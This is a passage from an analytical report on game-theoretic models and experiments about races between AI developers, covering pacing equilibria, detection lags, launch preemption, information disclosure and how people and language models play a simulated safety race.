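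When p is between 0.51 and 0.92, a player should take precautions only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. The confidence it needs falls from 68% at p = 0.6 to 19% at p = 0.8, so at 0.8 a player that has no idea what its rival will do should take precautions (own arithmetic).

Carelessness is risk-dominant at risk levels below 0.66, which make up more than half of the range in which all-safe is collectively better. The experiment's two higher risk levels, 0.6 and 0.9, both have two equilibria. Risk dominance predicts carelessness at 0.6, just below the threshold, and carefulness at 0.9, well above it.

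Always being careful is a much weaker strategy when players can change their behaviour between rounds. Suppose the race lasts exactly nine rounds, p is 0.9 and a player skips precautions only in the first round. Against a rival that is always careful, the player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Its risk of disaster is 0.1 because it was careless in one of the nine rounds. It averages 99, compared with 59 for being careful in every round (own arithmetic). Fernández Domingos and Han show that always being careful is therefore never an equilibrium in any of their three treatments once players can use such strategies.

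A reciprocator prevents this by skipping precautions in the second round, which makes the score even again. At p = 0.9, the only equilibrium is for both players to be reciprocators, who then take precautions in every round. At 0.1 and 0.6, starting careless is the equilibrium, and two players that start this way and copy each other stay careless until the end. In simulations with 100 players and a β of 2, reciprocators prevail once p exceeds about 0.6, close to the 0.66 from the simpler comparison.

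Reciprocators succeed partly because the experiment's rules allow only a player that wins or ties to suffer a disaster. A reciprocator facing a careless rival stays half a step behind, so it keeps its 16.6 of income at no risk, while two careless players average 6.8 each at p = 0.9 (own arithmetic). Falling slightly behind wouldn't protect a real company from the consequences of its own careless work, or from a disaster caused by the leader.

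### From a hundred imitators to a few companies

There are few leading AI companies, and they can reason about one another instead of just copying whoever earns most. Even if they only copied, their small number would make a considerable difference. Applying Han and colleagues' imitation rule to the nine-round game gives a threshold of 0.66 for a population of 100, 0.75 for five, 0.83 for three and 0.96 for two (own arithmetic). Because 0.96 is higher than 0.92, two imitators can end up careless even when each would do better by taking precautions, whatever the other did.

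This happens because imitators copy whoever earns more. At p = 0.93, a careless developer facing a careful one averages 8.5, while the careful one averages 5.4. The careful developer then copies its rival, and both average 4.8. In a large population, careful developers also race against each other and earn enough for others to copy them, but when there are only two developers, there is no other careful pair to copy.

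Developers can also imitate success only if they can see each other's results. Companies that release new products every few months can see which approaches work, so the theory may fit such recurring races reasonably well. In a race for a prize that someone can win only once, nobody can see the final payoffs until it is too late to change strategy. Even in the experiment, where players saw each other's results after every round, Fernández Domingos and Han's model matched their behaviour best with a β of only 0.01. At that value, a player has a 52% chance of copying another who earns 10 more, compared with 50% for one who earns the same.

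The starting point matters more than the three zones suggest. In the 100-round race at p = 0.75, both outcomes are equilibria and carelessness is risk-dominant. But if all 100 developers start out careful, one careless newcomer has less than a one in 100 billion chance of converting the others (own arithmetic). The prediction that carelessness prevails describes an average over an extremely long time, during which the population can switch many times. Over any realistic period, developers would keep behaving as they did at the start, whether that was careful or careless.

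Companies that can see each other's choices may also avoid the problem. Polborn points out that if players move one after another, only the best of the simultaneous game's equilibria remains. If one developer in the nine-round game at p = 0.6 commits first, visibly and irrevocably, for the whole race, its rival does best to copy it. The first developer then gets 59 by taking precautions and 27 by skipping them, so it takes them, even though carelessness is risk-dominant. With such commitments, all-safe is the outcome from p = 0.51 upwards instead of from 0.66. Below 0.51, committing first to precautions doesn't help, because the rival gains by skipping them.

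Such commitments are hard to make when a company can quietly reverse its decision or hide its actions. In those cases, risk dominance is still useful for measuring how much trust companies need, though not for forecasting what they will copy. A board that can't tell what its only rival will do might reasonably treat both choices as equally likely, which gives the same 0.66 threshold without assuming that companies copy each other. With several rivals, the formula for N developers corresponds to treating every possible number of careful rivals, from none to all, as equally likely. A board with better information should use its own estimate of how likely its rivals are to comply.

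## When developers can watch each other, pause and resume

In most of the games so far, each developer chooses once, for the whole race. A real company can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, and its rivals can respond. Fudenberg and Koh model this and find that the threat of a future race can keep two firms at a safe pace without outside enforcement.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

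In this model, a disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability passes the safety threshold, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm's capability is the total distance it has covered, moving at speed 1 when it races and 0 when it pauses. A firm can end a pause at any time. The threshold advances at a speed g between 0 and 1. While the leader is above the threshold, disaster occurs at a hazard rate that is either constant or grows with the leader's distance above it.

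A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's capability at rate β. If α is 2 and β is 1, one more unit of its own capability multiplies the firm's profit by about 7.4, and one more unit of its rival's capability divides it by about 2.7. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. The discount rate, r, measures how much less a firm values profits that arrive later.

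A firm that slows from speed 1 to speed g while its rival does not loses α(1 − g) of profit growth. If its rival slows down too, the firm regains β(1 − g), so its net loss is (α − β)(1 − g). These two losses are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's theorem.

| Hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

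Below the lower cutoff, a firm that races from a level start can secure the racing payoff whatever its rival does, because the rival can at best keep up, so the firm won't accept less from pacing. Between the cutoffs, slowing down is worthwhile if both firms do it but not if only one does. Above the upper cutoff, even a leader whose rival always races would gain by slowing to the threshold's speed for a while.

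Suppose α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and the hazard is constant above the threshold. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.0. Relative to the current rate of profit, all future profits are worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 0.40, under pacing and 1/(r − (α − β) + hazard) under racing.

| Hazard | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing and pacing |
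| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing only |

*Values for two firms that start level at the safety threshold (own arithmetic).*

The theorem covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the position of the threshold. If firms can also react to past behaviour, permanent pacing is still impossible at a hazard of 0.3, but other arrangements might be possible. Fudenberg and Koh can rule out everything except perpetual racing only if firms discount the future heavily enough. In this example, r plus the hazard would have to exceed 5, but it is only 3.3 (own arithmetic).

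If the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. Patient firms then find pacing more attractive, because the worst hazards come late in a race.

Faster safety progress also favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up little speed. If rivalry strengthens, with β rising from 1 to 1.8 so that firms gain mostly at each other's expense, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1 but the upper one stays at 1.0 (own arithmetic). Each firm then loses very little when they all slow down together, but a firm that slows down alone loses as much as before.

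### What the ability to respond changes

To see what difference watching makes, suppose instead that each firm had to choose a speed, either g or 1, at the start and keep it forever.

| Hazard | Both pace | Races while rival paces | Paces while rival races | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.43 | Deadlock |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
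| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.31 | Stag hunt |

*Value to one firm if both speeds are fixed forever (own arithmetic).*

At a hazard of 0.9, pacing isn't an equilibrium when speeds are fixed, because a firm whose rival paces does better by racing, which gets it 0.42. Pacing becomes an equilibrium once firms can respond to each other. At a hazard of 1.2, pacing and racing are both equilibria with fixed speeds, but racing is no longer one when firms can adjust. At 0.3, letting firms watch each other makes no difference, because both prefer to race anyway.

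The threat of a permanent race sustains pacing at 0.9. Both firms pace until either one stops, and then both race forever. Game theorists call this a *grim trigger*. Each firm sees the other's speed immediately, so a firm that speeds up gains no lead before its rival speeds up too. Speeding up therefore lowers its value from 0.40 to 0.34.

The threat to race is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that will race forever, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under this condition, two firms that start level at the threshold can sustain permanent pacing if and only if it gives each firm at least as high a payoff as joint racing. A harsher punishment wouldn't help, because joint racing already gives each firm the lowest payoff it can get in any equilibrium.

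All-safe fares much better here than in the earlier sections. In Han and colleagues' short race, precautions became collectively worthwhile at a disaster probability of 0.33 but self-sustaining only at 0.67. Here the same comparison determines whether precautions are worthwhile and whether they are self-sustaining, so firms can sustain mutual restraint whenever they prefer it. They can still fail to reach it, because racing remains an equilibrium too.

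The result also holds for more general profit functions, but pacing must be more profitable than racing at every capability level the firms will pass through. If both firms can foresee a point where racing will be more profitable, the threat of a race will no longer deter them there, and they can't sustain permanent pacing beforehand.

Above the upper cutoff, the threat isn't credible, but the firms don't need it. At a hazard of 1.2, racing against a rival that keeps pacing is worth only 0.37.

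### Letting a rival catch up

A grim trigger is fragile because one false alarm starts a permanent race. Pacing can also survive under a more forgiving strategy, in which a firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader holds back, and they pace together once they are level. The leader's willingness to wait depends on what it expects to happen next.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and the follower is at 0.10. The hazard grows with distance, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader. If it instead slows down until the follower catches up, it gets only 0.3396 if both then race, but 0.370 (own arithmetic) if both then pace. The leader makes the same initial sacrifice in both cases, so whether it is worthwhile depends on whether the follower will slow down later.

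Firms can also start pacing too late. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level prefer to keep racing if waiting for safety would take more than about 0.12 units of time. Safety falls that far behind once they have raced past the threshold for 0.12 units. At a hazard of 1.2, the longest wait they would accept is about 0.19 units (own arithmetic). So even where pacing is the only equilibrium for firms at the threshold, firms well beyond it may keep racing.

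In this model, a late pause is unattractive because existing systems remain hazardous until safety catches up, so a firm that pauses loses growth and stays exposed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume instead that danger comes only from pushing capabilities further. In their model, a firm that stops keeps its profits and, if its rival stops too, faces no more risk. Whether a late pause is worthwhile therefore depends on whether the danger comes from the systems developers already have or from the next ones they would build.

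### Hidden progress

The threat of a race is weaker if a firm can speed up in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that an internal model stays hidden for a fixed lag L before the firm deploys it, and that only deployed models earn profits and create danger. A firm that stops pacing can therefore build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. The rival then races too but can't close the gap, because both firms are moving at full speed.

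For a constant hazard h, their formula gives the value of cheating as

(1 − e^(−kL))/k + e^(−kL)/(r − α + β + h), where k = r − α + βg + h.

The first term covers the period when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. Pacing survives if this value is no higher than 0.40. At a hazard of 0.9, it survives lags of up to about 0.61 units of time. After a lag that long, the cheater leads by 0.30 units of capability, which makes its profits about 36% higher than if its rival had kept level.

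| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

*Lags in units of model time, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5 (own arithmetic from Fudenberg and Koh's formula).*

Fast detection matters most when the danger only just justifies pacing. At a hazard of 0.6, even a short delay in detection makes cheating worthwhile. At 1.0 or above, a firm has no reason to cheat even if its rival will never find out.

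The length of these lags in calendar time depends on how long a unit is. If firms discount future profits at 10% a year, a discount rate of 3 per unit makes each unit 30 years long, so 0.61 units is about 18 years and a hazard of 0.9 is about 3% a year. If a unit is one year, the lag is about seven months, but firms then value a profit a year from now at only 5% of the same profit today (own arithmetic). The example shows how the lag depends on the danger, but estimating an actual lag would require real growth and discount rates.

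The result also depends on the assumption that hidden models are harmless. If an internal model could cause a disaster before its release, the cheater would face the danger before it received any extra profit. This would make cheating less attractive, so pacing could continue despite longer lags.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an "embedded evaluator", an outside organisation that tracks research inside the company. In *Racing to Ruin*, where each firm advances until it stops for good, slow detection does even more damage. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond the point at which it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm that stops at that point knows the other will see this and stop too. If detection is too slow, a firm gains little by stopping, because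 its rival keeps advancing and the danger continues. Both may then race forever, which makes disaster certain.

### When a launch can't be undone

In other models, the contest ends as soon as one developer launches a system. Such a launch is like a breach with an infinite detection lag, because the rival has lost before it can respond. In the example above, racing against a rival that never responds is worth 0.42 at a hazard of 0.9, so pacing fails. Without later punishment, restraint lasts only if launching first is unattractive in itself.

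Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two countries that could each launch artificial general intelligence. The system is safe with probability π, in which case the first to launch wins a prize V. Otherwise both countries lose D. The launch costs I. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

- for the country that launches, πV − (1 − π)D − I;
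- for its rival, −(1 − π)D.

The loss from disaster is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which the country prefers. It prefers to lead whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. But launching has a positive value only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because countries launch there even though they expect a net loss.

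Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 400. The suicide region then runs from 12.5 to 112.5. At a prize of 50, the leader expects −50 and the follower −80, so each would rather lead. Doubling D to 800 extends the region to 212.5 but doesn't change the value at which a country launches (own arithmetic), so a greater danger makes more launches harmful without preventing any.

This result depends on comparing only leading and following. If neither country launches, both get 0, which is better than −50. A country that expected its rival to wait would therefore wait too, and a larger D would give it more reason to do so. Tan deliberately leaves out this option because he treats the rival's acceleration as a given once the race is under way. In Papenhausen's game, the same cancellation made building the best reply to a rival that builds, but mutual restraint could still be an equilibrium. The suicide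 region therefore describes what happens after trust has failed, without showing that trust must fail.

Waiting is harder when countries disagree about how safe each system is. If a country thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 but its rival's only with probability 0.7, launching first appears to reduce the expected loss from disaster by 40. That is more than the launch costs, so the country would launch even if the prize were worth nothing (own arithmetic). Here a larger D affects the decision by making the country launch sooner. If each country believes its own system is safer, both have this reason to launch early.

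Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper without peer review, models how early such a launch might come. A product improves with development time, and the first firm to release one gets a fixed share of the market. Suppose quality approaches its maximum at a rate of 1 per unit of time, firms discount at 0.1 and the first mover gets 70% of the market. A monopolist would release after 2.4 units, at 91% of maximum quality. With a rival, the first release comes after about 0.38 units, at 32% of maximum quality (own arithmetic). At that point, releasing first is worth the same as letting the rival go first and releasing a better product later. (Qi has both firms release at the early date, but by the paper's own payoffs, one of them would do better to wait.)

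### Withdrawing a product doesn't withdraw the advantage

Firms may rush to deploy AI systems even when they can withdraw them later. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy now or one period later. A firm that deploys now learns whether its system is safe and can withdraw it if it isn't, while one that waits can run tests. Even if the tests are perfect and waiting would maximise the firms' joint profits, both may deploy at once, because the first to enter keeps a larger share of the market if its system turns out to be safe. This is especially likely if their technologies are similar, because when one system is safe, the other probably is too, and a firm that waited would then face an established competitor.

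When firms can reverse a deployment, deploying early can teach both of them about the danger, a benefit that Tan's model lacks. Choi and colleagues find that when tests are poor, firms sometimes deploy too little because each waits to learn from the other's deployment. At lower levels of risk, the problem is instead that firms launch too early. At levels high enough, neither firm deploys early, whether they compete or coordinate.

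The important question is whether a rival can still take away the advantage of moving first. In Fudenberg and Koh's game with immediate detection, the rival can, because it starts racing before a gap opens. In the Toulouse model, the rival can't win back the customers it lost, even if the first firm withdraws its product.

### Waiting to learn, and laggards who don't

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that become better at handling a technology as they wait. In each period, a state can wait, launch the most powerful version it can build, or launch a weaker version that it understands better. The game ends when one state wins or causes a disaster. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, while losing lowers a state's payoff by e, which measures the enmity between them and is always less than 1.

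If two equally advanced states wait until the technology is safe, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is e/2. If a state launches the powerful version now, its expected loss is about equal to the chance of disaster, because it will probably win if disaster doesn't happen. So it is tempted to launch if that chance is below about e/2, which is 15% when e is 0.3 and 30% when e is 0.6 (own arithmetic, ignoring failed launches). A state in this model holds back only if launching is too dangerous or losing isn't bad enough, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can hold back because of what their rival would do next.

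Safety improvements are less reliable when developers can watch each other, pause and resume. In an example with an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, Stafford and colleagues find that both states launch their most powerful version if it carries less than about a 17% risk. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. Lowering the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to launch when they might otherwise have held back, which could raise the overall chance of disaster. Lowering the risk below 16% helps again, because both states are already launching.

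In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a laggard can race to catch up without creating danger because only the more advanced firm's capability matters, but in Stafford and colleagues' model it can launch a risky system of its own. It tends to give up if it is far behind or not very hostile, but it may launch if it is hostile and close enough to win by cutting corners on safety. The danger falls when such a laggard catches up, so a leader could make the race safer by waiting for it, provided the laggard doesn't launch first.

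### Whether knowing a rival's progress helps

Fudenberg and Koh's advice to reveal internal progress appears to conflict with an earlier result. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that a race can become more dangerous when competitors know one another's capabilities. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describe that model and trace the result to its assumptions. Each competitor starts with a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, which is subtracted from its capability to give its performance. The best performer always wins, and its system causes a disaster unless its safety measures work.

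In a simple case with two competitors, each one's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. Safety ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means no danger, and losing is as bad as a disaster. If each competitor knows only its own capability, it does best by setting its safety level at half that capability. The average chance of disaster is then 33%. If both capabilities are public, the laggard drops all safety to try to win, and the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead. The average chance of disaster rises to 42% (own arithmetic). The average lead equals the winner's average safety level in the private case, but any lead beyond 1 adds no safety, while a close race leaves almost none.

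*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. Its decisiveness parameter, m, determines how strongly performance affects the chance of winning. When m is 4, a developer with a performance lead of 0.5 wins 88% of the time. As m grows, the model approaches the one Armstrong and his co-authors studied, in which the better performer always wins.

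If two competitors know they are equally capable, and losing is again as bad as disaster, each chooses a safety level of 2/m, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is zero when m is 2, 50% when m is 4 and 90% when m is 20 (own arithmetic). Learning that a race is close therefore does great harm only if a small lead is enough to win.

A race can become safer when developers learn that it isn't close. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, which continued partly because the United States didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. Overall, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except in highly decisive races.

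Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. Whatever the competitors know, the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety counts. This is because each competitor can rely on the other's efforts, as countries do when they leave emission cuts to others. In the earlier draft, Emery and colleagues add that losers tend to be less capable and to take fewer precautions.

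All of these competitors choose their safety level once, so they can use information about a rival to decide how hard to compete, but not to reward its restraint or respond to a breach. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms start exactly level and know it, which is the worst situation in Armstrong and his co-authors' model. They can still pace themselves, because each would see the other speed up and could respond before losing its position. The results are compatible because knowing a rival's position can provoke a last sprint even though seeing how it behaves makes an agreement easier to keep when there is time to react.

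Even seeing what a rival does doesn't always help. In the last part of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop almost always do. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria, and somewhat faster detection can make matters worse. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for confirmation instead of stopping first, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Still faster detection removes the problem, because a firm that stops can then count on its rival to respond quickly.

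What a monitor should reveal depends on how close the race is to an irreversible step. Well before that step, detailed reports on internal progress give rivals time to respond to a breach of the agreed limit. Close to it, a report that two developers are level could push both to launch. A monitor could reduce that danger by confirming that each developer has kept to the limit without disclosing its progress.

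## What people and language models do in experimental races

In the games so far, developers know their payoffs and respond to them consistently. Fernández Domingos and Han tested this assumption by paying people to play a short race, and other researchers have since had language models play the same race. Older experiments, mostly about climate change, show how groups behave when a disaster would hit every member.

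### A race between two strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and 340 of them completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one anonymous rival under the rules described earlier. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards. In every round, a company moved 1 step by choosing "Safe" or 1.5 steps by choosing "Unsafe". Both players then saw each other's choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

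The prize of 100 units was worth £2. Players who always chose Unsafe faced a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% of a "setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportionally lower for players who chose Unsafe less often. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so losers kept their income from the rounds, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

### The two predictions made in advance

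Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and people's attitude to risk to predict how careless they were.

The results supported neither prediction. From the second round onwards, participants skipped precautions 56% of the time in both conditions. The study was too small to detect a slight difference. By my calculation, which treats players as independent, the data are compatible with a drop of at most about five percentage points from the 60% condition to the 90% condition.

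The experimenters measured attitudes to risk by having each participant choose one of six gambles before the race. These ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. People who chose the riskier gambles were no more careless in the race than the others.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% condition after the first results differed from their model's predictions. Participants skipped precautions 64% of the time in this condition, significantly more than in the 60% and 90% conditions. But this comparison wasn't part of the original plan, and the groups differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% condition, compared with 23% in the 60% condition and 43% in the 90% condition. In regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between conditions are no longer significant.

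### Responding to the rival's last move

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. These analyses are exploratory, so they are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals. If the rival had skipped precautions in the previous round, the odds that a player would skip them were about 2.3 times as high. That would raise a 50% chance of skipping them to about 70% (this report's calculation). Players who skipped precautions in the first round also tended to skip them more often later.

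Some of this may reflect differences between pairs rather than responses within them. If both members of a pair are careless throughout, each one's careless moves follow the other's even if neither is reacting. In a second regression that gives each pair its own baseline, the estimated response to a rival's careless move after a player's own careful one is about half as large and just misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

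The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. When both players had just been careful, each additional step behind raised the odds of skipping precautions by about 34% (own arithmetic). This result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first move. Among players who had just skipped precautions, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead being more careless. One likely reason is that careless players move faster, so many of the leaders were inclined to be careless from the start.

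Only the winner can suffer a setback, which may also explain part of the effect. A player who is well behind and expects to lose can skip precautions for the extra income at no risk. We can't tell from the choices alone whether such a player is trying to catch up or has given up on the prize.

### Carelessness where all-safe would pay

These results fit poorly with the thresholds. Both players do better under all-safe once the maximum risk exceeds 13%, and all-safe is an equilibrium from 51% if players are either always careful or always careless. The table compares people's choices with the predictions that *Humans Are More Diverse* reports for the imitation model under strong selection.

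| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better for the pair | None-safe, narrowly | All-safe | All-safe |
| Predicted carelessness | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Observed carelessness | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Average payoff if both are always careful | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Average payoff at the observed rate | 61 | 43 | 32 |

*Results by maximum risk. Observed rates are from the second round onwards. The last row is own arithmetic for two players who tie after nine rounds.*

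The model predicts a switch from almost complete carelessness to almost complete care, but people's behaviour hardly changed. Their carelessness didn't reduce their earnings at 10%, but at 90% they lost nearly half of what they could have earned if both had been careful.

Players who skipped precautions were not necessarily making a mistake. Suppose the maximum risk is 90%, the race lasts nine rounds, and a player knows that its rival will skip precautions in five of them. If the player is always careful, it loses the prize and averages about 7. If it skips precautions in six rounds, it wins by half a step and averages about 46 after accounting for the risk (own arithmetic). Being careful alone was therefore a poor choice against a typical participant, even though two careful players would have got 59 each. A race can go badly even when it is well inside the range where all-safe is an equilibrium,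 because that equilibrium helps only players who expect each other to be careful.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026) tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in this game. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. The researchers compared the models' first five rounds with those of 340 people.

GPT-5-nano skipped precautions least often, 17% of the time, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average of 56%. The three Gemini models skipped precautions most often, at 73% to 83%.

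| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

*Share of choices that skipped precautions, by maximum risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.*

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk. It skipped precautions in nearly every decision when the risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. Its overall rate of 33% suggests that it also usually took precautions at 60%. This pattern is close to the one that would give the pair the highest payoff if both players had to make the same choice. Two copies of one model may achieve this more easily than two people, because copies tend to choose alike, so one rarely takes precautions while the other skips them.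 The experiment therefore doesn't show how Claude Opus 5 would play against a different model or a person.

People's behaviour was much more varied. When the researchers grouped players by their moves and relative positions, they found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, while every Claude Opus 5 player fitted one of two and 95% of GPT-5-nano players fitted one of three. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average but behaved differently. About half of its races fitted none of the eleven patterns, and its next choice was only weakly related to its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did. Someone using language models to predict a real race could get the average right and still misjudge how developers would respond to a breach.

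Changing the prompt's description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised the models' carelessness by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitude to risk made almost no difference, but that attitude was their own, whereas the models were told what kind of executive to play.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. The researchers checked comprehension in detail for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small and not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 37% of those that required working out the current state of the race and 17% of those about average payoffs. Its choices also changed when the researchers renamed the two options "P" and "Q". The seven models may have understood the game better, but we can't tell from their choices alone whether they weighed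 the risks.

### Races with three to five companies

Adding companies to this game should make restraint harder. The compliance threshold rises from 0.51 with two companies to 0.69 with three, 0.78 with four and 0.83 with five, while the collective threshold rises only from 0.13 to 0.33 (own arithmetic). A maximum risk of 60% therefore gives a stag hunt for two companies but a prisoner's dilemma for three or more. A maximum risk of 90% gives a stag hunt for all four group sizes.

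*Humans Are More Diverse* tested larger groups with only two models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, in 180 races.

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

*Share of choices that skipped precautions, averaged over the three maximum risks.*

Neither model became steadily more careless as the group grew. GPT-5.4-nano was much more careless in these races than in its two-company ones, where it skipped precautions about half the time. The increase was largest at 60%, where the type of game changes, at about 37 percentage points. But carelessness also rose by about 26 points at 10% and 27 points at 90% (own arithmetic), where the type of game stays the same, so the change in game doesn't explain the whole increase. The researchers didn't run a matching two-company condition, and larger groups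 also had longer prompts and different payoff rules, so the difference might have little to do with the number of rivals.

A company's position in the race affected the choices of only one of the two models, GPT-5-nano. Without a personality in its prompt, it skipped precautions 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. The pattern reversed when the prompt described a bold executive, with 63% when leading and 50% when last. The researchers suspect the same problem as in the human data, which is that a company that often skips precautions is more likely to be in the lead.

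### When a disaster hits the whole group

In all of these races, a setback hurts only the careless player. In experiments on collective risk, a group loses together. In the original experiment, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave each of six players €40 (*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*). In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, players kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%.

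If everyone pays a fair share of €20, each keeps €20. If nobody pays, each keeps an average of €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90% (own arithmetic). Paying is clearly worthwhile for the group only at 90%. At that risk the game has two equilibria, like a stag hunt. A player does best to pay if all the others pay their shares, but gains nothing by paying if nobody else does, because one player can't reach the target alone.

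Even so, only about half of the groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90%, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated this condition in a later experiment. Groups therefore did not cooperate reliably even when they faced a shared, very likely loss and knew how to avoid it.

Groups are much better at avoiding a shared disaster when they know how much they must contribute. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports that if players know where the danger threshold lies, they are virtually certain to act together to avoid it, even if they are unsure how bad crossing it would be. If they don't know where it lies, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again and cooperation collapses. AI developers are in the second situation. Nobody knows at what level of capability, or after how many skipped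 tests, a disaster becomes likely, so a developer can always hope that one more step will be safe. Better estimates of where danger begins could therefore do more to encourage restraint than more frightening descriptions of the disaster.

Communication also helps. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups of 3, 7 or 11 people played a similar game. Groups that could exchange simple messages about their mood and expectations kept investing even when they had fallen far behind the target. Larger groups reached the target less often than smaller ones.

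Sharing a risk doesn't by itself seem to make people more cooperative than facing it separately. In *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas*, Vesely and Wengström had 160 people in groups of four divide tokens between themselves and a common project. There were three versions: one without risk, one where chance decided separately for each player whether the tokens paid anything, and one where chance decided this for the whole group at once. People contributed more in both risky versions than in the one without risk, but contributions didn't differ significantly between the two risky versions. The study could have missed effects that were smaller than medium-sized. Players also couldn't change the risk, so the study didn't test whether people take more care when their own carelessness could ruin others.

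Climate games also differ from an AI race in that players can make up the difference when someone pays too little into the common fund. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) divided groups of 18 into six "countries" of three and found that some players exploited this by paying too little and leaving the rest to choose between covering the gap and risking everything. A careful AI developer usually can't make up for a careless rival, because its own tests don't make the rival's system safer, so it can't be exploited in this way but also can't rescue the group.

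### From small bonuses to companies and states

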